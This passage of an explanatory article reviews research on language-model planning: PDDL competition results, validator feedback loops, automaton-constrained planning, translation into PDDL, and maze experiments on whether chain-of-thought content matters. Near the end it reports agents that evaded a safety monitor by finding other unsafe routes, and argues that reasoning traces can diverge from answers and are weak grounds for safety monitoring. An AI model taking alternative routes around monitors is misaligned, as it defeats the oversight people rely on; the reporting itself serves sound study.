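| Miconic (running an elevator) | 36 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 16 | 14 | 31 | 34 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes into place) | 15 | 15 | 22 | 22 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 45 | 45 | 30 | 38 |
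| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| Total of 360 | 245 | 205 | 234 | 253 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, Scorpion Maidu 234 and Gemini 3 Pro 233. GPT-5 solved 205 and LAMA 204. This ability is recent, as OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-3.5 solved none.

The plans are also far longer than anything GPT-4 managed in 2023. Several have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote a valid elevator plan with 1,729. If errors were independent, a model would need about 99.65% accuracy per step to have an even chance of completing a 200-step plan.

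Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planners is uncertain because it is only 11 tasks out of 360 and each model had only one attempt per task. The lead also depends on comparing Gemini with one planner at a time. Running all three planners and keeping any valid plan would solve at least 253 tasks. The safest conclusion seems to be that the best language model performs about as well as a leading planner.

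Their strengths differ a lot, though. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns, such as making sandwiches or collecting spanners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer than half as many Rovers tasks as LAMA, and it also trailed in Sokoban, Transport and Miconic. Repetition can't fully explain the differences, because running an elevator in Miconic is repetitive too, and all three planners solved every task there.

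In Blocksworld, Gemini's reasoning often followed the strategy of unstacking every block onto the table and then building the goal. Stechly and colleagues had to spell out this algorithm for GPT-4 in 2024. Gemini used it without a Blocksworld example in the prompt, though its training data surely included the problem.

### The same problems with random names

To test how much the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, objects and properties with random strings. GPT-4.1 then solved no tasks. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, fell from 157 tasks to 93, and GPT-5 from 205 to 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231, three fewer than Scorpion Maidu solved. By the standard that GPT-4 failed in 2023, this is strong evidence that Gemini works with the rules themselves.

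Gemini's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure despite the random names, so it could have drawn on solutions from its training. It never identified the other four domains, yet it did nearly as well on them as it had with the original names, losing four tasks in Childsnack and one each in Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. It also lost a net seven tasks across the four recognized domains, so recognizing a domain gave it no visible advantage when the names changed.

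Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 Transport tasks with random names and 30 with ordinary ones, and the earlier Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random names than with ordinary ones. Meaningless names are unlikely to make a task easier, so a difference of about four tasks in one domain may come from the randomness of a single attempt.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The extra reasoning may be why it lost so few tasks, but the experiment doesn't test this because it didn't stop the model from writing more.

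Language models need far more computing power than conventional planners. The planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and often finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialized chips. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time, even when they solve as many tasks. There is therefore little practical reason to try a language model first on a problem that is already written in PDDL.

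### How much of the progress comes from written reasoning?

These results refute the claim that language models can't produce valid plans for sizable problems, but they don't show how much written reasoning contributes. Unlike GPT-4.1, GPT-5 writes a long chain of thought before answering, but its training also differs. The prompt asked only for the plan, so GPT-4.1 probably wrote little or no reasoning first. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement likely comes from training on problems that require reasoning, but such training changes the model's weights as well as the text it writes.

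In a closer comparison, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. On the smallest puzzles, the models did as well or better without thinking. On medium-sized puzzles, thinking gave a clear advantage, even when the non-thinking version could use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. Written reasoning let these models solve larger puzzles, but both versions failed on the largest ones.

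Prompts that ask for reasoning have a less certain effect. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compared six prompting strategies on four older models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The models read each task in English, and their plans were checked for validity against a PDDL version they couldn't see. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or for a plan before the solution, raised success by up to 20 percentage points in three of the four models, but none of these gains remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

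The prompts may still have had an effect, because a study with only 40 solvable tasks can easily miss a real improvement. A gain of 20 percentage points would mean only eight more solved tasks. The evidence on token use is clearer. The more elaborate strategies used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as simply asking for a plan, without a clear benefit.

The amount of reasoning a model writes gives another clue. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems designed so that they could calculate the length of the shortest plan. Every block on top of a goal block costs two actions, one to unstack it and one to put it down. Adding each goal block after the first to the new tower costs two more. For a set of goal blocks *T*, the shortest plan therefore has this many actions:

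*C* = Σ 2 · depth(*b*) + 2(|*T*| − 1)

The sum runs over the goal blocks *b* in *T*, depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of *b*, and |*T*| is the number of goal blocks. In one 50-block problem, the goal is to put block 3 on top of block 16. Seven blocks are on top of block 3 and three are on top of block 16, so the shortest plan takes 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions. In the published summary of its reasoning, Gemini traces which blocks are on top of each goal block, lists them and works through them from the top down.

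When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per action in the shortest plan, or roughly 1,000 for a 22-action problem. The ratio stayed about the same as problems grew, while many failures came near the upper end of the token range. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model carries out an algorithm step by step and uses the text as working memory. The pattern fits that account but doesn't prove it, since longer problems could lead to longer text for other reasons. Running the same model on the same problems with a strict limit on its reasoning would be a better test.

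The study also reports that Gemini found shortest plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at about 25. But the planners had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the competition study. The problems also suit a model that knows the standard strategy, because each goal block sits in a separate tower and the model can clear one tower at a time. Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in this series but only 21% with a shortest plan, which conflicts with their statement that its successful plans stay at the shortest possible length. With two goal blocks in each tower, Gemini solved about as many problems, but only 10% with a shortest plan.

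### A valid plan without a guarantee

The plan validator VAL confirmed that Gemini's 245 competition plans are valid. Before that check, nobody could know which of Gemini's answers would work. A higher success rate makes invalid plans less common, but it doesn't guarantee that every plan the model produces is valid.

The language models are not complete either, meaning they aren't guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists, even with enough time and memory. A complete planner has that guarantee but can still run out of time, and LAMA also failed to solve many of the 360 tasks in the time allowed.

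The competition study counts only valid plans, so it can't show whether models recognize unsolvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten such tasks and told the models that they could declare a goal unachievable. The models did so in fewer than 10% of runs on the unsolvable tasks and almost never on solvable ones, so they seem to have treated nearly every task as solvable. Reasoning models may do better, but the researchers cite an earlier result in which o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, recognized only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems.

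### A small puzzle with a low success rate

A model that writes valid plans with hundreds of steps may still fail at the 8-puzzle, which never needs more than 31 moves. The puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three grid, and a player slides neighboring tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave 50 of these puzzles to four models, which could not use code or other tools. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the stronger GPT-5-Thinking, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B.

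GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the puzzles on its first attempt when the examples in its prompt imitated a search algorithm by estimating how far each tile was from its place. It solved 22% with ordinary worked examples and about 8% with only the rules. The examples didn't help the other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with only the rules and none with either set of examples, and Llama never solved any.

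The contrast with the competition results suggests that a plan's length is a poor measure of its difficulty. In Blocksworld, a model can follow a fixed procedure and leave correctly placed blocks where they are. In the 8-puzzle, moving one tile into position often pushes another out, so the model has to look ahead or know a more complicated procedure. GPT-5's low score on Sokoban fits this explanation, since a badly placed box can block the others. But Schepanowski and Ling used only one kind of puzzle, and the four models they tested are now old.

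Models solved more puzzles when they had more attempts. The researchers let them continue from the last valid board, told them what had gone wrong and gave them the length of the shortest solution. With this help, GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of the puzzles. Its successful runs took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens, and used 49 moves where 21 would have been enough.

To prevent illegal moves, Schepanowski and Ling also had a program list the legal moves at each turn. The model chose one, and the program made the move and showed the new board. No model solved any puzzle within 50 moves. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. GPT-5-mini usually kept making legal moves until it ran out of turns. It averaged nearly 47 moves, which brought it only about six steps closer to the goal.

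The researchers take this as evidence that the models plan poorly even when they are given the legal moves. However, the total failure may reflect interrupted reasoning as much as weak planning. At each turn, the model saw the current board, the legal moves and its previous move, but apparently not its earlier reasoning or the other boards it had visited. In the first experiment, by contrast, it could work out a complete solution before answering.

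Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found a smaller drop when agents acted one step at a time, with the best success rate falling from 78% to 40%. The agents should have done at least as well as a model that only wrote plans, because they could look up the task, the current state and their past actions at any time, and could have written a complete plan before carrying it out. They acted far more often than they checked the current state, and most of their failed runs ended with an action whose preconditions didn't hold.

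## Adding a checker or a formal planner to get guarantees

Corrêa and colleagues used the validator VAL to grade plans after Gemini had finished them. Developers can also build a validator into the planning system so that no invalid plan reaches the user. The validator can reject faulty plans until the model writes a valid one, or it can limit the model's choices as it writes. Alternatively, developers can have the model translate the task into PDDL and leave the planning to a conventional planner.

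### Rejecting faulty plans

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a loop in which a language model suggests plans and outside programs, called critics, check them. Take the three-block problem again, in which B sits on A, C stands on the table, and the goal is a tower with C on A and A on B. With VAL as the critic, the loop might run like this:

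1. The model writes the same faulty plan as before, which goes straight from unstacking B to picking up A.
2. VAL simulates the plan. After the first action the hand holds B, so VAL rejects the second action, which requires an empty hand.
3. The system puts the reason for the rejection into a new prompt.
4. The model revises the plan by adding "put down B" after the first action.
5. VAL simulates all six actions and finds that the last state satisfies the goal, and the system releases the plan.

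The feedback in the third step can be as short as "No, try again", or it can list every error. Some critics can also suggest a repair.

The loop is sound if its critic is sound, because the system never returns a plan that VAL has rejected. It isn't complete, since the model may run out of attempts before writing a valid plan. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest varying the prompts so that the model tries different kinds of plans, which makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

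GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, compared with about 34% on a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 34% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve more than 99% of the problems, so GPT-4 probably kept failing on the same hard ones. It solved 70% of package delivery problems but only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, where it rarely suggested a plausible plan for VAL to check.

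The critic has to be a separate program because GPT-4 was bad at checking its own work. In one experiment, it had to color the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a color. It did worse when it criticized and revised its answers than when it answered only once, partly because it rejected correct colorings.

Language models have since become much better planners, so the first half of the paper's title is out of date. A checker is still useful with a strong model. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 competition problems, and a system that checked its plans with VAL could have detected each failure and asked for another plan.

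### Blocking disallowed steps

*Formal-LLM* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) prevents invalid steps instead of rejecting them afterward. A developer writes the rules as a formal grammar, and software turns it into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. At each step, the prompt lists only the actions the automaton allows in its current state, and the model picks one.

An automaton for the three-block problem could have two states, one for an empty hand and one for a full hand. It lets the model pick up or unstack a block when the hand is empty, and only put down or stack the held block when the hand is full. After the model unstacks B from A, the hand is full, so the automaton doesn't allow "pick up A" and the model can't make the mistake that VAL caught in the first design.

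But a grammar enforces only the rules written into it, and this automaton doesn't record which blocks are clear. Suppose the model stacks B on C, then picks up A and stacks it on B. The hand is now empty, so the automaton allows "pick up C", even though C is at the bottom of the tower.

A developer could add a state for every possible arrangement of the blocks. That takes 22 states for three blocks but more than 100 million for ten. For larger problems, a program that calculates the legal actions at each step is more practical. Schepanowski and Ling used one for the 8-puzzle, although none of their models solved the puzzle that way.

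Li and colleagues mainly used their method to combine image and text tools, where the rules are simpler. A tool that expects an image, for example, fails if it receives text. One of their tasks is to name the objects in a blurry black-and-white photo. The automaton starts from the required output, which is text, and works backward:

- The model first chooses a tool that produces text. It might pick visual question answering, which needs both an image and a text as input.
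- For the image, it can use the original photo or a tool that produces an image. It picks a tool that adds color to the photo.
- For the text, it picks a tool that classifies the original photo. No inputs are missing now, so the plan is complete.

The automaton keeps track of missing inputs with a stack, a simple form of memory that lets it handle plans with several branches.

A plan may use each tool only once, so the model sometimes runs out of suitable tools. The system then goes back to the last step with an untried option. Unlike the loop with VAL, this system is guaranteed to find a plan that obeys the rules if one exists, because it can try every branch.

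All of GPT-4's plans were executable with the automaton, compared with 53% when it received only the task and 76% when it also received worked examples. Its average score improved much less, from 0.47 with worked examples to 0.49 with the automaton, and on tasks that produce text the examples did better (0.63 against 0.51). The automaton rules out plans that can't run, but the model still has to choose a good one from the rest.

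### Leaving the search to a planner

In the third design, the language model translates the user's description into PDDL, including the possible actions if nobody has supplied them. A conventional planner such as Fast Downward, rather than the model, then searches for a plan. If the PDDL contains errors or the planner finds no plan, the system sends the error messages back to the model, which repairs the PDDL.

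The planner's soundness and completeness apply only to the task as the PDDL describes it. Real systems also set a time limit, and *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the planner runs out of time, nobody can tell whether the task is impossible or just needs a longer search.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind. A language model called the orchestrator reads the error messages and chooses which specialized agent should make the next repair. One agent fixes syntax, for example, and another checks whether the PDDL leaves out part of the user's description. The system is limited to four rounds per problem. The table shows its success rates in percent on four PlanBench tasks, averaged over three runs of 50 problems each.

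| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with PDDL agents | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with PDDL agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots (moving and stacking crates) | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

The PDDL agents made an enormous difference to GPT-5.4 and practically none to Gemini 3 Flash, which averaged about 97% to 98% either way.

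Without the agents, GPT-5.4 averaged only 28%, which is odd because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same tasks under the same condition. GPT-5.4 may have written little or no reasoning before answering. If so, the comparison mostly shows that a planner can replace written reasoning on these tasks, and is weaker evidence on whether a planner helps a model that reasons at length.

The grading adds some uncertainty. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each plan with a reference plan. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the success rate on a single task varied by as much as 12 percentage points. GPT-5.4's gains are far too large to be explained by this variation, but Gemini's differences, all below one point, are too small to distinguish from it.

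Translating a problem into PDDL can also make a capable model worse. On long Sokoban puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone and 20% with the PDDL agents. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68%, while GPT-5-mini improved from about 13% to 34%. Evidently, a model that can solve a puzzle directly can't always describe it correctly in PDDL.

### A valid plan for the wrong task

The planner works only from the PDDL, so it can't detect when the PDDL misstates what the user wanted. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery task in which the model correctly lists the package, the truck, the starting point and the destination but leaves out a road. The PDDL is well formed, but the truck can't move, so the planner finds no plan. The planner's error report helps the model find and add the missing road.

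This error is easy to detect because it makes the task unsolvable. But if the model had written down the wrong destination, the planner would have returned a valid plan for delivering the package to the wrong place. Repairs meant to make a task solvable can also introduce errors. If the road doesn't exist in the real world, adding it to the PDDL produces a plan that fails there.

For the same reason, a translation system's high success rate may include wrong translations. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to write PDDL and combined it with Fast Downward. They report a success rate of 87.3% on 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems, compared with 60.5% for Claude 4.6 and 6.2% for GPT-5.2 writing plans directly. But they define planner success as the planner solving the model's PDDL, so a solvable description of the wrong task can count as a success.

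Translation has improved a great deal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which older models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of tasks correctly. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They supplied the rules for the actions, so the models only had to write the objects, the initial state and the goal. Their system accepted a translation if it was well formed, the planner found a plan, VAL confirmed the plan, and a second language model judged that the PDDL matched the description.

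On one set of 59 classical planning problems, the system accepted all of GPT-5.5's translations, but four weren't equivalent to the reference version. Claude Opus 4.7 got all 60 right after repairs. So the best models now translate simple tasks almost perfectly, but a translation can still pass every check and be wrong.

The results look much worse for PDDL 2.1, an extension that adds time and numbers. Without a worked example, the system accepted 98% of GPT-5.5's translations, but only 7% matched the reference. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 93% and 25%. These figures probably overstate the errors, because a match must contain the same facts as the reference, apart from object names, and a task may have several correct descriptions. Of GPT-5.5's 59 classical translations, 11 failed this comparison, but seven of those were equivalent to the reference. Rosa and colleagues had no equivalence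 test for PDDL 2.1, so the true error rate is unknown.

Using a language model to catch mistranslations is risky too. Rosa and colleagues read 24 translations and agreed with the critic on only 13. The critic had accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones. The sample is small, and the critic in their main experiments was the older GPT-4.1 mini. False rejections can do harm because the model then "repairs" a translation that was already correct. On one set of problems, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's translations that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% during repairs.

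A planner can't resolve an ambiguous task description. La Malfa and colleagues also tested Natural Plan, a benchmark about scheduling meetings and trips. On trip planning, GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% alone and 3.3% with the PDDL agents. When they examined these low scores, they found that the benchmark counts a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only in the city of departure.

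### The cost of repairs

A system that calls a large model after every failed check can become expensive. Mangannavar and colleagues found that the orchestrator in La Malfa and colleagues' design cost about $0.18 to $0.22 per task with GPT-5-mini and about $0.06 to $0.08 with Gemini 3 Flash. The whole system made roughly four to seven language-model calls per task.

Mangannavar and colleagues then replaced the large orchestrator with Llama 3 8B. They recorded which repair GPT-5-mini chose at each step, kept only the runs that ended in a plan the validator accepted, and trained the small model to make the same choices. Three fixed rules handle the obvious choices, such as stopping once the plan is valid. The cost fell to $0.004 per task, and the system made only two or three calls to language models. These figures cover choosing the repairs, so the agents that carry them out may add to the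 cost.

The new system's accuracy is harder to judge. Mangannavar and colleagues report 94.9% on PlanBench, compared with 91.6% for GPT-5-mini and 97.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. On Natural Plan, they report 88.8%, compared with 51.5% for GPT-5-mini and 91.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. The four comparison figures are identical to the averages in La Malfa and colleagues' study, which used GPT-5-mini to compare plans with reference answers. Mangannavar and colleagues count a plan as successful if the validator accepts it, which doesn't test whether the PDDL matches the user's request. If they reused the earlier averages, they calculated the 37-point gain over GPT-5-mini on Natural Plan from two different measures.

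Repairs also add little when the first translation is good. The planner could solve only 9.7% of the well-formed PDDL that Jiang and colleagues' Llama model wrote before training. Training raised this to 80.1%, and adding repairs raised it only to 80.7%. In Rosa and colleagues' tests on classical problems, GPT-5.5's first translation passed every check at least 93% of the time.

### Tasks without a complete checker

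VAL can check a Blocksworld plan completely because the PDDL contains all the rules and the whole goal. Nobody can write a complete list of requirements for a good vacation or a persuasive essay, but programs can still check some of them. Kambhampati and colleagues separate hard requirements, such as budgets and timelines, from soft ones, such as style and personal preferences. A language model can judge the soft requirements, but its judgments aren't guaranteed to be correct.

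They tried this on a travel planning benchmark where GPT-3.5-Turbo had succeeded at most 0.7% of the time with ordinary prompting. Their critics checked requirements such as the budget and the variety of attractions, and the model had up to ten rounds to revise its plan. They report about six times the baseline success rate, which would still be only about 4%. With light human supervision, a language model also listed the kinds of critics the task needed, and models wrote working code for several of them.

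A plan that passes such partial checks has none of the faults the critics can detect, but may have others. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to NASA mission planning, where human and automated reviewers can each certify only that they have no objection from their own point of view.

Software tests work similarly. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the test is correct, a failure proves that the program has a fault, while a pass shows only that the program gave the expected result for that input. A failed test gives the model a specific problem to fix, and some software agents also respond to it by spending more effort.

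Other programs check each action just before the agent carries it out. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of household agents in which such monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, so an agent may still fail at the whole task. In another study, of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain. No approach they reviewed was sound, complete and practical for large tasks while also representing the user's request faithfully and leaving the agent useful.

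## Maze experiments: does the content of the reasoning matter?

A program such as VAL can check a plan, but no comparable program can check the prose a reasoning model writes before it, because ordinary language is ambiguous. A phrase like "wait, that can't be right" has no exact meaning to test. So when a model writes plausible reasoning and then a correct answer, it is hard to tell whether the reasoning was sound and whether the answer depended on it. Mazes make both questions easier to study, because a model can learn to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm before giving its path, and a program can check every line.

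### A search record, line by line

The algorithm is A*, which finds shortest paths. It keeps a list of cells it has discovered but not yet explored, and it always explores the cell *n* with the lowest value of

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *g*(*n*) is the number of steps from the start to *n*, and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the steps left to the goal. In these experiments, *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. This estimate is never too high, so the path A* finds is a shortest one.

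In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) turned these searches into text that a language model can learn to write. Their example is a three-by-three maze with its start at (0, 2) and its goal at (1, 0). "Create" means A\* adds a cell to its list, and "close" means it explores the cell. The numbers after each "c" are *g* and *h*.

| Record | What happens |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | The start goes on the list |
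| close 0 2 c0 c3 | A* explores the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | It finds one open neighbor |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | It explores that cell |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | It finds a cell with *f* = 3 |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | It finds another cell with *f* = 3 |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | It breaks the tie and explores (0, 0) |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | It finds the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | It explores the goal, and the search ends |

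Lehnert and colleagues trained some models to write only the path through a maze, such as (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0), and others to write a record containing search steps before the path. The models that wrote the record first solved more mazes than larger models trained on paths alone, even with a tenth of the training examples. Lehnert and colleagues credited the search steps for the improvement.

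Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, asked whether the records must be correct to have this effect. Their checking program replays a model's record one line at a time. It rejects the record if, for example, a line adds a wall or explores a cell that no earlier line added. The record must also reach the goal, and the path it implies must match the path the model gives as its answer. The program's list of errors doesn't include exploring cells in the wrong order, so a valid record describes a legal search but not necessarily the one A* would have made.

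### Records from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. They used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B but cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which reduced the model from about half a billion parameters to about 380 million. One model learned to write only the solution. Another learned to write the correct record of an A* search first. A third trained on shuffled records, so each maze came with its own correct path but the record of a search through a different maze.

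The test set had 1,000 mazes of each of five types. Three types, named after the algorithms that generate them (Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first), have no loops. The drunkard's walk type has caves with looping corridors. In the random type, which Lehnert and colleagues also used, 30% to 50% of the cells are walls. The table shows the percentage of mazes for which each model gave a legal path to the goal, not necessarily the shortest.

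| Trained on | Records | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random mazes | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random mazes | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

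The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record themselves. They typically described a search that began somewhere other than the start of the maze they were given. Yet on Wilson mazes, the model trained on swapped records did about as well as the one trained on correct records, and far better than the one trained without records. On random mazes, swapped records worked much better than correct ones. The researchers repeated that comparison with different starting weights and got a similar result on random mazes (86.8% with swapped records, 64.9% with correct ones).

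*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) sets out the two main explanations for why written reasoning helps. Either the model uses the facts and intermediate results in the text, or the extra tokens give it more computation before it answers. Swapped records helped, which rules out the first explanation for these mazes, at least in its usual form, but doesn't establish the second. A record from another maze still shows which cells border each other and how distances change from one to the next, so it could teach a model about grids in general. Valmeekam and colleagues didn't train a model on meaningless filler of the same length, which would have helped separate the effect of learning about grids from that of extra computation.

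Swapped records may also have done better than correct ones partly because they are easier to write. A model trained on correct records has to complete a search that fits the maze, while one trained on swapped records can write any plausible search. For the models trained on random mazes, the first failure was a malformed line in 31% of the correct-record model's records, compared with 4% of the swapped-record model's.

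### How closely validity and accuracy go together

In Valmeekam and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on correct records of Wilson mazes produced a valid record for 97.7% of the Wilson mazes it solved. The model trained on correct records of random mazes did so for 81.1% of the random mazes it solved. These figures don't show the "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct solutions and valid records that the paper describes.

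Combining the paper's accuracy figures with its error counts shows that, across all five types of maze, the Wilson-trained model reached the goal in only about 3% of cases where its record was invalid. The model trained on random mazes did so in about 10%. For these models, an invalid record was a strong sign that the path would also be wrong.

The connection between correct paths and valid records weakens on harder problems. The researchers trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes with records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes that needed records in that range, it solved 67.8%, and 87.9% of its correct paths had valid records. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and only 51.8% of its correct paths had valid records.

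Reinforcement learning weakened the link between valid records and correct paths much more in one model. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models further with GRPO, a method that has a model write several answers to each problem and reinforces the better ones. The model trained on random mazes with correct records improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own type of maze, while the share of its correct paths with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Correct paths with valid records fell from about 46% of those mazes to 39%, so the whole gain came from correct paths with invalid records. Across all five types of maze, the model reached the goal in roughly half the cases in which its record was invalid, up from a tenth before GRPO.

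This is the paper's best evidence that validity and accuracy can diverge, because developers train large reasoning models in a similar way. But it didn't happen to the Wilson-trained model, whose records stayed valid about 98% of the time as its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%. Reinforcement learning also raised the swapped model's accuracy on Wilson mazes from 83.3% to 99.5%, though that model never wrote a valid record.

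Models trained on a mix of correct and swapped records did worse than models trained on either kind alone. With 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was 64.7% when a quarter of the records were swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters, but it rose again when all the records were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. This seems plausible, since a model trained on a mixture can't learn either to rely on its record or to ignore it. After reinforcement learning, however, the order among the mixtures reversed, and the model with three quarters of its records swapped did best, at 91.2%.

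### Long records and easy mazes

A long chain of thought does not necessarily mean that the model is working on a hard problem, though people often read it that way. Valmeekam and colleagues compared the length of each model's record with the length of the real A* record for the same maze. Over all maze types, the two lengths had almost no linear correlation for the Wilson-trained model (0.008). That model also solved only 5 of 100 grids that had no maze in them, and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

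On the Wilson mazes it had trained on, though, the model wrote longer records for mazes that took A* longer to solve, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This relationship disappeared on random mazes, none of which the model solved. A very long record on those mazes mostly meant that the model was lost.

### The same experiment in English

In a follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary text, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. The records were written as English sentences, such as "Adding Node with coordinates (16,15) in the open list", followed by the two costs. The sentences have a fixed form, so a program can still check them.

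| Fine-tuned on | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Solutions only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct records | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped records | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the first experiment, because the model improved greatly even with swapped records. But it improved just as much without any records, so the swapped ones probably didn't help, and on cave mazes they seem to have made results worse. Correct records gave the best results on four of the five maze types, with a large advantage on depth-first mazes. On the three loop-free types, every correct path came with a valid record.

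The first experiment's most surprising result, that irrelevant records are much better than none, therefore didn't hold for the pretrained model. The researchers note that Qwen3 may have seen maze problems before and needed to learn only the answer format. If so, the follow-up is a poor test of how records help a model learn to search, though the same doubt applies to almost any experiment on a large pretrained model.

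### The case against reading the text as thinking

In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, the same group (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that the text a model writes before its answer may help the model without meaning anything reliable to a human reader. They accept that the text sometimes makes sense, but think this may be a by-product of training on human writing. They conclude that people should check the answer itself, and shouldn't depend on the reasoning to monitor a model where safety is critical.

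DeepSeek-R1's developers reported an "aha moment" in its reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that writing "aha" affects the next forward pass only by adding one token to the context. This is a good reason not to infer a sudden insight from the word, but it doesn't show that the rest of the text is meaningless, because a useful intermediate result also reaches later passes only as extra tokens in the context.

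Their argument about trust doesn't depend on how models work. In an experiment by members of the group, people saw answers they couldn't check themselves, either alone, with the model's reasoning, or with a summary of that reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made them more likely to accept an answer, even when it was wrong.

As an alternative to "thinking", they suggest regarding the intermediate text as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. If *T* is the task and *PA* is the added text, the idea is that

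P(solved | *T* + *PA*) > P(solved | *T*)

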